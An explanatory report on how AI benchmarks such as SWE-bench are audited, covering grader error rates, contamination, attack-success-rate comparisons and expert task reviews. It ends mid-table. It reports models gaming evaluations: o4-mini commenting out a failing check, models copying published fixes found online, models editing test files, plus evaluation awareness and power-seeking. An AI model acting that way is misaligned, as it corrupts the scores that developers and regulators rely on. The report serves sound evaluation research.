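# How AI evaluations are audited before their results are trusted

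## How a model's behaviour becomes a score, and what an audit checks

An AI evaluation is a procedure for scoring a model, from the tasks the model receives to the number reported. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, so that people can compare models. Benchmarks have long influenced AI research. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces the rise of deep learning to 2012, when a neural network beat rival programs on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images. Developers now use benchmark scores to advertise new models, companies use them to choose tools, and European law refers to them.

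An audit of an evaluation checks that procedure, ideally before anyone relies on the score. It may find a task that nobody could solve from its text, a test that fails correct answers, or a model that memorised the answers in training. The coding benchmark SWE-bench is a good example for learning the parts of an evaluation, because its developers documented every step and several groups have since audited it.

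### From a bug report to a score

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a language model can repair real software. Its tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers keep code and discuss changes to it. Users report bugs there in posts called issues. A programmer may respond with a pull request, a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran each candidate's tests without the human fix and with it. They discarded candidates that would not install or run, and those on which no test went from failing to passing, which left the benchmark's 2,294 tasks.

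Every task has a problem statement (the text of the issue), the code before the fix, a set of tests, and the human fix, which the benchmark's authors treat as the correct answer, or reference solution. The model receives only the problem statement and the old code.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a sound task, taken from SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. A user reported that the function kernS crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1) and included the lines that reproduced the crash. The model has to find the fault in SymPy's code and write a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. The test, which is hidden from the model, calls kernS on the same expression and checks that the result equals 2x/(x−1).

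The harness then takes over. This is the software that gives tasks to a model, runs its answers and records scores. For each patch, the SWE-bench harness:

1. resets the project to its state before the fix;
2. loads a software environment that suits that release of the project, and installs the project in it;
3. adds the hidden tests;
4. applies the model's patch, with one automatic attempt at repair if the patch does not fit;
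5. runs the tests and reads the resulting log to find which of them passed.

Two groups of tests count. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the bug is gone. Pass-to-pass tests passed both times, so they check that the patch has not broken something else. A typical task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The model solves the task only if every one of them passes, and a test that is missing from the log counts as failed. There is no partial credit. The score is a plain average:

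score = 100 × (tasks on which every listed test passes) ÷ (all tasks)

When Jimenez and colleagues published the benchmark, the best model they tested, Claude 2, scored 1.96%.

### How each link can fail

The first link is the task text. In one task, the text is a report from a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, who noticed that a function accepted an argument called "copy" but ignored it, and asked whether they had missed something. A programmer could reasonably make the argument work, remove it, or conclude that nothing was wrong. The maintainers chose to keep it for the time being and warn users that it would be removed. The hidden test passes only if the code issues that warning in the maintainers' exact words, which they settled in a discussion the model cannot see. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible for that reason.

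The environment is the set-up in which the model works and the tests run. If the environment has the wrong version of Python, some tests fail no matter what the patch contains.

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it act in steps, for instance by opening a file, running a command and reading the output. A poor scaffold hides ability that the model has. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, measured 33% for DeepSeek R1-0528 with their own tools, while its developer had reported 57.6% with another scaffold. They also saw models fail tasks only because the models could not call the tools correctly. These scores measure a model and its scaffold together, so comparing two models means little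 if their scaffolds differ.

The harness counts a missing test as failed, so if the log reader cannot parse even a single test's line, the harness scores a correct patch as a failure.

The grader is whatever decides whether an answer passes. In SWE-bench it is test code; elsewhere it may be an answer key, a person or another language model, called an LLM judge. A grader can be too strict, as with scikit-learn's warning, or too lax. For example, a patch that handled only the expression in the kernS report would pass that hidden check, as a real repair would.

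Aggregation combines many results into one number, and what that number means depends on the rule used. Suppose a model solves a certain task on 30% of its attempts. If the score is the average over single attempts, the model gets 0.3 for that task. If the task counts as solved when any of five independent attempts succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. Both rules are valid, but a reader who mistakes the second score for the first will expect the model to succeed far more often in daily use than it will.

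The last step is the report, where the usual fault is claiming more than the test measured. Brand and Denain point out that nearly half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task version of SWE-bench that most developers came to use, come from one project, the web framework Django. They also note that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of the 500 tasks in under an hour. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can fix small, well-described bugs in well-known Python projects, but much weaker evidence that it can design a new system or work in a company's private code.

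### Which way the errors push

A grader lowers the score when it fails a correct answer (a false reject) and raises it when it passes a wrong one (a false accept). In safety tests, the grader often looks for harmful output, and a false accept is then a harmless response that it counts as harmful. This error raises the attack success rate, the share of attempts to elicit harmful output that the grader counts as successful, and makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

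Contamination occurs when a model is trained on the tasks or answers later used to test it. It raises the score above what the model would get on unseen tasks of the same difficulty. SWE-bench is vulnerable because its issues and fixes are public and developers train models on public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from Django, where the rule for valid usernames let a stray line break through. OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, no information about the task except its identification number. The model returned details of the task description and reproduced the corrected rule word for word.

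Contamination can also hide false rejects. A model that memorized scikit-learn's warning in training will pass a test that is unfair to every model that didn't. The two errors then partly cancel in the average score, which may look plausible even though both errors remain.

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, usually through a false accept. *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, the US standards institute, describes a task in which OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an internal check fail. The model commented out the check, so it no longer ran, and the tests passed.

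A model may also find the answer while the test is running, for example by downloading a newer version of the project in which someone has already fixed the bug. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, call this solution contamination. NIST distinguishes it from contamination in training because it can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model. An evaluator can prevent it by cutting off internet access, but that does not remove answers the model learned in training. Hamin and Edelman found that models had successfully cheated this way in at least 0.1% of CAISI's logs for SWE-bench Verified. In 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor reported a much higher rate for a newer model, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max, which had found the published fix on the web and copied it almost verbatim in 57% of the runs at issue. The two percentages come from different set-ups and are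 not directly comparable, but differences in method alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

### The 2024 repair of SWE-bench

Jimenez and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem with strict tests. They removed tasks whose tests called functions that the human fix had introduced, since no model could guess an arbitrary new name. Their filter missed the scikit-learn task because the arbitrary element was the wording of a message, not a function name.

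By August 2024 OpenAI had concluded that faults like this made models look weaker than they were, and it worked with the benchmark's authors on a cleaner version. It had 93 developers with Python experience screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Each developer first had to pass a trial on tasks that OpenAI's engineers had already labelled. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the problem statement was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3. The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague text and 61.1% for unfair tests, and with other faults included the screening removed 68.3%. OpenAI assembled the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the remainder, taking as many of the long tasks as it could and choosing the rest at random.

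The 68.3% of tasks that were discarded probably included some sound ones. If each developer wrongly flagged a sound task one time in ten, independently of the others, the rule would discard 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of sound tasks. OpenAI said its filter was probably overzealous, but accepted this because it wanted to be confident in the tasks it kept.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Some of that rise could have come from an easier mix of tasks, because Verified has a smaller share that take more than an hour. OpenAI therefore compared scores within bands of similar difficulty. Scores rose there too, most clearly in the two easiest bands, which contain most of the tasks, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

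The screening was also lopsided because the developers rated every task for false rejects but could report overly lenient tests only in a free-text box for other problems. Verified therefore addressed one kind of error, false rejects. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after a further audit found flawed tests and contamination.

### What an audit checks

Most audits put some of the following questions to an evaluation, and few put all of them.

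1. Is the task solvable as written? Running the reference solution is the obvious test, but it proves only that one answer can pass. The scikit-learn task survives it easily. The auditor also needs a competent person to read the text without the solution and judge whether the requirements follow from it.

2. Does the grader accept all correct answers, and only those? This takes two experiments. The auditor feeds the grader correct answers that differ from the reference solution, and then wrong answers that look right. For LLM judges, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the AI institutes of nine countries and the European Union, recommends comparison with human judgements on a representative sample.

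3. Can the model reach the answers or the scoring code? The auditor searches the environment for leftover solutions, project history and open internet access, and probes the model for memorised answers. Reading transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did during a test, shows whether it used any of them. CAISI's transcripts show models editing SWE-bench's test files, to no effect, because the harness restores those files before grading.

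4. Can someone else repeat the run? That requires a record of the model version, the company that served it, the code and every setting. Even then results vary. A model's output can change between identical requests with deliberate randomness switched off, and two providers may serve the same model in versions of different quality. One run per task, which is what OpenAI used to compare scaffolds in 2024, gives no measure of this variation.

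5. Does the number support the claim that someone makes from it? The technical term is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. A related worry is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, since a model that behaves differently under test yields a score that may not carry over to ordinary use.

All five questions concern the procedure. An audit of a model instead uses evaluations to find out what the model can do or whether it is safe. If a model fails the scikit-learn task, an audit of the model records a missing skill, but an audit of the procedure records a faulty test, which may cancel the first finding. If the procedure passes its audit, its results deserve to be taken seriously, whether good or bad, but the model may still be unsafe. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025)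 at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 100 critical studies and concluded that benchmarks need as much scrutiny as the models they are meant to evaluate.

### Who audits, and what rides on it

Benchmark authors do the first checks, as Jimenez and colleagues did with their filters. Model developers also audit benchmarks and have the money to hire dozens of engineers, but they have a stake in the result because removing tasks that their models fail raises their scores. OpenAI reduced that problem in 2024 by publishing its instructions and the engineers' ratings so that anyone could check them. Outside researchers and government bodies such as CAISI have less of a stake but often have fewer resources. Brand and Denain examined 40 of the tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, found 14 of them invalid, and estimated that 5–10% of SWE-bench Verified was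 flawed. Searching failed tasks can reveal false rejects but not false accepts, which are among the tasks that models pass, and Brand and Denain warned that passing patches might contain undetected bugs.

The consequences of a scoring error depend on who uses the score. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* states that "these results inform OpenAI's deployment and safety decisions". In 2024 the company used SWE-bench, among other evaluations, to judge whether a model had reached the "Medium" level of risk for autonomous action under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. For that purpose a false reject is the more worrying error, since it can keep a capable model below the Medium threshold. A company buying a coding tool, by contrast, loses money when false accepts or contamination inflate the score.

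Regulators have also begun to depend on these scores. Eriksson and colleagues list several provisions of the EU AI Act that involve benchmarks, including the rules for deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. The EU's code of practice for such models requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, but there are still few agreed ways to show that they are. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in January 2026 with a draft of voluntary guidance, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail with audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset that exists.

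## What grading errors do to a reported score

Suppose an audit finds that a grader fails one correct answer in ten and passes one wrong answer in ten. These errors cancel only for a model that is right exactly half the time, because the first rate applies to its correct answers and the second to its wrong ones. How far a score moves therefore depends on the model's accuracy as well as the grader's error rates.

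### The error formula

Let p be the model's true success rate, s the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Correct answers add sp to the observed rate q, and wrong answers add f(1 − p):

q = sp + f(1 − p)

For a model with p = 0.60 and the grader above (s = 0.90, f = 0.10), q is 0.54 + 0.04, or 0.58, which is two points too low. Now take a second model that also has p = 0.60 but whose wrong answers are more plausible, so that 30% of them pass. Its score is 0.54 + 0.12, or 0.66. A leaderboard would put it eight points ahead of the first model, although the two are equally able.

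Using the same grader for both models does not prevent this, because its error rates may differ between the models. If s and f are the same for both, the observed gap is (s − f) times the true gap. The grader above would then shrink every gap by a fifth but keep the models in the right order.

Anyone who knows s and f can undo the distortion by solving for p:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

This gives 0.60 for both models in the example. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). To estimate s and f, people must grade a fairly large sample of answers that the judge has also graded. For a judge with s = 0.90 and f = 0.30 that reports a score of 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that it takes about 200 human labels to get a confidence interval narrower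 than ten points, however many answers the judge grades. They also show that such a judge overrates models whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates those above.

Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the correction can also make things worse. The study tested two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, whose answer key supplied the true accuracy. The judge, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. In biology, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, but the judge's scores were 69.9% and 82.6%, which turned Gemma's lead of about five points into a deficit of nearly thirteen. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and it passed more than 60% of each model's wrong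 answers.

Correcting both scores with the judge's error rates on Qwen widened Gemma's deficit to 33 points. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to show which model was ahead. The correction divides by s − f, which was only about 0.09 for Gemma, so small errors in the estimated rates became large errors in the result. A different method, which relies more on the human labels when the judge is poor, identified the right leader but made its lead three times too large.

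The size of the reversal in Fiedler's test may be unusual. The judge's task was harder than most because it did not see the final answer, and some of its "errors" may have been fair verdicts on bad reasoning that happened to end at the right option. A correct ranking is also poor evidence that the scores behind it are correct. On Fiedler's law questions, the judge scored both models at around 70% when their true accuracy was just over 30%. The two errors happened to be nearly equal, so the measured gap between the models was 2.5 points, almost exactly the true 2.6.

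### Why rare events suffer most

When a grader looks for harmful responses, p is the true harmful rate, s the share of harmful responses that the grader flags, and f the share of harmless ones that it flags. With s = 0.90 and f = 0.10 as before, the formula gives:

| True harmful rate | Reported rate | Share of flagged responses that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% | 8% |
| 5% | 14% | 32% |
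| 20% | 26% | 69% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |

At a true rate of 5%, the reported rate is nearly three times too high and only about a third of the flagged cases are real. Harmless responses outnumber harmful ones by 19 to 1, so even a modest error rate on the harmless ones produces more false flags than true ones. The last column is the grader's precision, the share of its flags that are real, and s is its recall, the share of real cases that it flags. Recall is 90% in every row, so a reader who knows only the recall can't tell what share of the flags are real.

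The same errors make improvements look smaller. If a developer cut the true rate from 5% to 1%, the reported rate would fall from 14% to 10.8%. Any pass mark also has to be adjusted. A company that tolerates harmful responses in at most 5% of cases should compare this grader's figure with 14%, before allowing for uncertainty. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates such an adjusted threshold from a small set of human-labelled answers.

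At least half of the flags are right only if s/f is at least (1 − p)/p. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) works through this requirement for predictions of rare violence. At a base rate of 1%, a tool must be 99 times as likely to flag a true case as it is to flag a false one. The grader in the table is only nine times as likely.

Even a grader with a low error rate can inflate the reported rate of a rare behavior. *SysAdmin* (2026) gave seven models system-administration tasks and looked for power-seeking, such as acquiring access or resources that the task did not call for. An LLM judge flagged 51 of 2,800 runs, or 1.82%. Human reviewers rejected 11 of those flags, which left 40, or 1.43%. The judge had wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the benign runs, but those errors made up more than a fifth of its flags because nearly all the runs were benign.

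The number of missed cases is less certain. The reviewers read only a sample of the 2,749 unflagged runs, agreed with the judge on every run they read, and assumed that the rest were benign too. If 1% of the unflagged runs were power-seeking, there would be 27 more cases and the true rate would be about 2.4%, above the judge's figure instead of below it. In a separate check, the judge flagged all 40 runs in which the researchers had told a model to seek power, but power-seeking is probably easier to spot when it follows an explicit instruction.

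### What repeated tries do

False accepts add up when a task counts as solved if any one attempt passes. If a model cannot do a task at all and the grader passes 1% of wrong answers, the model has a 1% chance of a false success on one attempt. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

That figure assumes that every wrong answer has an independent 1% chance of being accepted. If the 1% instead comes from one task in a hundred whose tests pass any answer, 100 attempts inflate the score no more than one does. To predict the inflation, an auditor therefore needs to know how the errors are spread over tasks as well as the average false accept rate.

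In practice, people often have a model retry until an answer passes and then use that answer. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses this procedure, with a random choice if several answers pass. For one model making N independent tries, the chance of ending up with a correct answer is

(sp / q) × [1 − (1 − q)ᴺ]

The first factor is the precision, which does not depend on N. The second is the chance that at least one answer passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. With p = 0.05 and the grader from the table, ten tries end in a passing answer 78% of the time but in a correct one only 25% of the time.

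Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how imperfect tests limit the accuracy a model can reach by retrying, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They generated at least 200 solutions per problem from each model on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and ran those that passed the original tests against a much larger set of tests. Among the solutions that passed the original tests, weaker models had a larger share of wrong ones. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weak models write fragile code whose bugs the original tests miss. They may be right, but some of the pattern would appear even if the tests passed the same share of every model's wrong answers, because weaker models produce more wrong answers. When they also applied a penalty for each wrong answer used,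 the best number of attempts was often below ten.

Grading errors affect difficult tasks most. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves that, among tasks on which only one try in N passes, the expected share of passes that are false rises with N. An auditor with time to check only some of the solved tasks would do well to start with those the model solved least often.

### Sampling error and bias

The error bars that sometimes accompany a score describe a different problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a larger population of possible questions. For tasks scored as pass or fail, the standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one such sample to another, is

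√(q(1 − q) / n)

where n is the number of tasks. A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5 points either way. Four times as many tasks would halve it. This error matters for claims about similar tasks in general. NIST separates that quantity, which it calls generalized accuracy, from accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, and advises different calculations for each.

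The formula assumes that the questions are independent. When Miller allowed for related questions on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The 1.8 points may also be too low for SWE-bench Verified, where nearly half the tasks come from one project, Django. Comparing two models question by question reduces the standard error of the difference between their scores, because both tend to do badly on the same questions. Even so, small leads are often noise. In one public comparison of models, *evalci* (2026) found that a third of the gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard were not statistically significant.

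Adding tasks narrows the confidence interval around a score but does not reduce grader bias. In the earlier example, the model's true rate is 60% and its expected score is 58%. With 500 tasks, the 95% interval around 58% runs from about 54% to 62%, which includes the true rate. With 50,000 tasks, the interval runs from 57.6% to 58.4%, which excludes it.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) checked exact matching, a method that accepts an answer only if its text agrees with the key. Exact matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers, often because they paraphrased the key, and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. These errors all lower the score, so adding more questions will not cancel them out. An LLM judge can also give the same answer different verdicts on different runs. Averaging the runs reduces that variation but leaves systematic error unchanged.

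Error from the choice of judge falls somewhere between noise and bias. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three LLM judges rate 141 responses to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Differences between the judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the overall estimate, and their disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 17%. Ordinary error bars omit this variance, and in Messing's safety and political-ideology examples they were 53–70% too small. Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings of the instructions would halve the standard error at nine times the cost. But three judges can share a mistake, and Messing notes that only outside ground truth can show whether they are correct.

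### When attack success rates are not comparable

So far we have assumed that p means the same thing for every model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this is often untrue of published attack success rates. Researchers use these rates to claim that one model is safer than another, or that one jailbreak (a method for getting a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse) works better than another. These claims are about underlying probabilities, which the observed rates only estimate. Comparing two rates makes sense if the two probabilities are comparable, a condition they call conceptual coherence, and if each rate is a valid measurement of its probability. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it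 enrolled.

Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own jailbreak and 31% for a rival on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. The rival method got one response per harmful request. Their own method sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the one most likely to count as a success. If each response has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will succeed. The two rates therefore measure different things, and the gap between them does not show which method is stronger.

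Chouldechova and colleagues then re-ran the experiment on two Llama 2 models to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of the retries. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20% under all but the most random settings, but the rate for the best of 49 responses climbed as the settings became more random. In another test, they sent 160 plain requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at high randomness. They got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% with about 50 tries, though with a different judge.

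Real attackers also retry, which is a good reason to measure success over many tries, but if one method gets 392 tries, the other should too. The rival method had produced 500 versions of its attack on each request, so Huang and colleagues could have tested 392 of them.

Measurement can still fail once the quantities match. Some requests may not be harmful. The set of 160 includes one for tips on using adult dating apps, and Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of its ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. The judge's error rates may also differ between models, which can distort a comparison even if the judge is equally accurate on each. In Chouldechova and colleagues' worked example, two systems both give harmful responses to exactly half of the requests and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the reported rates are 60% and 46%. By the error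 formula, this happens if s and f are 0.90 and 0.30 for one system and 0.76 and 0.16 for the other. Something similar happened with Anthropic's Claude 2.1, which had a safe way of responding that two judges often mistook for harm, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Later audits have measured how widely the error rates of safety graders vary.

The argument applies only to success rates, because a single working jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, whatever the rate.

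### Construct validity

With a perfect grader and equal tries, q equals p, but p is still only the success rate on a certain set of tasks. Whether those tasks represent "reasoning" or "safety" is a question of construct validity, a concept psychologists developed for traits that can't be observed directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) breaks a benchmark's argument into four parts: a phenomenon, a task that represents it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering the problems, the metric is exact matching, and the claim is whatever someone concludes about a model's reasoning.

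Several kinds of evidence bear on whether the argument holds. A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of the phenomenon, and predictive validity if its scores forecast later performance. It has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity if they agree less with those of tests of different things. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked 56 benchmarks for convergent and discriminant validity by comparing how each one ranked 53 models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a measure of social bias, resembled those on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests, so a model could look less biased on it mainly by reasoning better. Weak agreement is a less serious problem, because two benchmarks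 may define "bias" differently and both be sound, but a reader cannot then use one in place of the other.

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark authors argue that their benchmarks are valid. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and the language model GPT-4o mini narrowed those to 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

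Most papers (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only artificial ones. All the questions came from whatever data was at hand in 12.3% of cases, and some of them did in another 27.0%. Choosing questions this way can bias a test even if the grading has no errors. For example, questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators use numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so success on them does not predict success with large numbers, which language models struggle with.

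For scoring, 81.3% used exact matching at least in part, and 17.1% used an LLM judge. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most did not account even for the sampling error that Miller's formula handles. 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark measured what they said it did.

These figures describe what papers reported, and a benchmark may be valid even if its paper gives no argument for its validity. Only one expert read most of the papers. On the 46 that a second expert also read, agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Individual percentages could shift with different reviewers, though hardly enough to change the finding that statistical testing is uncommon. The review did not cover benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

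Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations with a checklist. The checklist includes separating the skill being tested from others the task happens to require, checking for contamination, and studying the errors models make. They applied it to GSM8K and judged the benchmark generally valid for grade-school mathematics, although contamination had probably raised scores over time. They were more cautious about treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning, because the problems also test reading comprehension and nobody had measured how much each skill contributes.

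## Expert reviews of tasks and answer keys

The most direct way to find a grader's mistakes is to have subject experts read each task alongside the test or answer key that grades it and decide whether a competent person could pass. In 2026 OpenAI did this for two coding benchmarks, and other groups did it for exams in mathematics and science.

### SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, so it had at least six experienced software engineers independently review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. Another team then checked every issue the engineers raised, to guard against the over-flagging that OpenAI had accepted in 2024.

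OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the best model or person. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required implementation details that the task description doesn't mention. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description leaves out. Another 5.1% had various other faults.

One over-specific test comes from a task based on Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user had complained that pyreverse, Pylint's tool for drawing class diagrams, ignored type hints, which record what type of value a variable should hold. The maintainers' fix included a new function called get_annotation, and the hidden test file imports that function by name. If a model writes the same function under another name, the import fails and none of the tests in that file run. Jimenez and colleagues tried to filter out tasks like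 this in 2023, but this one remained, and three developers let it through in 2024.

A SymPy task shows how tests can end up checking features that the task text doesn't mention. A user reported that the function nthroot_mod, which solves equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p), misses the root x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The maintainers fixed this and two other reported problems in one pull request. The task text includes only the report about the missing root, but the tests cover all three problems. OpenAI often saw models fix the missing root but fail the tests for the other two problems.

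The 59.4% is 82 of the 138 tasks the engineers reviewed, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* gave it as a share of the whole benchmark, which makes the finding more than three times too large. The 16.4% is a minimum, because the engineers did not review the other 362 tasks.

These faults cause false rejects, so they lower the benchmark's scores rather than inflate them. If no model could pass the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. A model at 80.9% would then be solving about 97% of the solvable tasks, and the slow progress would be weak evidence about the models.

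### Probing models for memorised answers

Some models still passed those tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the task's text does not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions that Django added such a parameter around version 4.1, which suggests that the model had learned about it from the project's release notes.

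To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the task's description, tests and human fix, and 15 turns to draw details out of the other model, changing its approach as it went. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the other model had revealed, on a scale from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away, and OpenAI's staff read the examples they published.

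All three models reproduced parts of the human fix or the task text for at least some tasks, but some of the published examples are stronger evidence of memorization than others. The task's identification number was enough to get Gemini to produce the corrected rule for usernames, which is hard to explain unless it had memorized the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, but the human fix had deleted those lines. A model receives the old code with the task anyway, so having memorized it is little help, and the example may show only that Claude was trained on Astropy. GPT-5.2 reproduced a two-line fix after GPT-5 hinted at what the fix should achieve, but a programmer who knew Django well might have guessed most of it.

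OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks produced strong evidence, so readers cannot use the probe to calculate how many points to subtract from a score. It also chose models that do not reason at length before answering, which it acknowledged were probably less capable than those at the top of the leaderboard. Older work suggests how large the effect can be. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of the coding benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, in which models did 32–62.5% better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones. Part of that gap may exist because common problems are also easier.

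Contamination and strict tests together make the 80.9% score very hard to interpret. If the model with that score passed none of the flawed tasks, it solved 97% of the others. If it passed 31 of them, as GPT-5.2 did, it solved only about 89% of the others and had more room to improve than the ceiling suggests.

### SWE-Bench Pro

In February OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. Scale AI, the data company that built it, had tried to avoid both problems. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, it took public tasks from projects whose licences discourage companies from training on the code. Human experts rewrote each issue as a problem statement with a list of requirements, and people checked that the tests were relevant and gave consistent results. When OpenAI checked SWE-Bench Pro for contamination, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete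 fix from memory.

The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of those tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the 286 in two ways. In one, agents built on its coding tool Codex inspected the project files, ran tests and studied how models had failed. They did this several times for each task, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers judged each task from its text, tests and reference solution before looking at the filter's analysis.

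The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI put the figure at about 30% and withdrew the recommendation it had made five months earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one broken task, from the OpenLibrary project, whose text asked for a single space where the hidden test expected two.

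The two reviews agreed on the type of fault in 74% of cases, but that figure does not measure whether they agreed that a task was broken. The engineers were more likely to call a task broken, and "not broken" was not their most common label for any of the 286 tasks. This suggests that the filter raised few false alarms, but OpenAI did not describe a control group of unflagged tasks. Engineers who know that every task they review has been flagged may find fault too readily, even if they form their own view first.

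### How a score can exceed the share of sound tasks

If 200 of the 731 tasks are broken, 531 are left, which is 72.6%. The best model scored 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even if it solved every one of the 531, it must also have passed at least 56 that the agent-assisted review called broken. The engineers' count makes the overlap larger:

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
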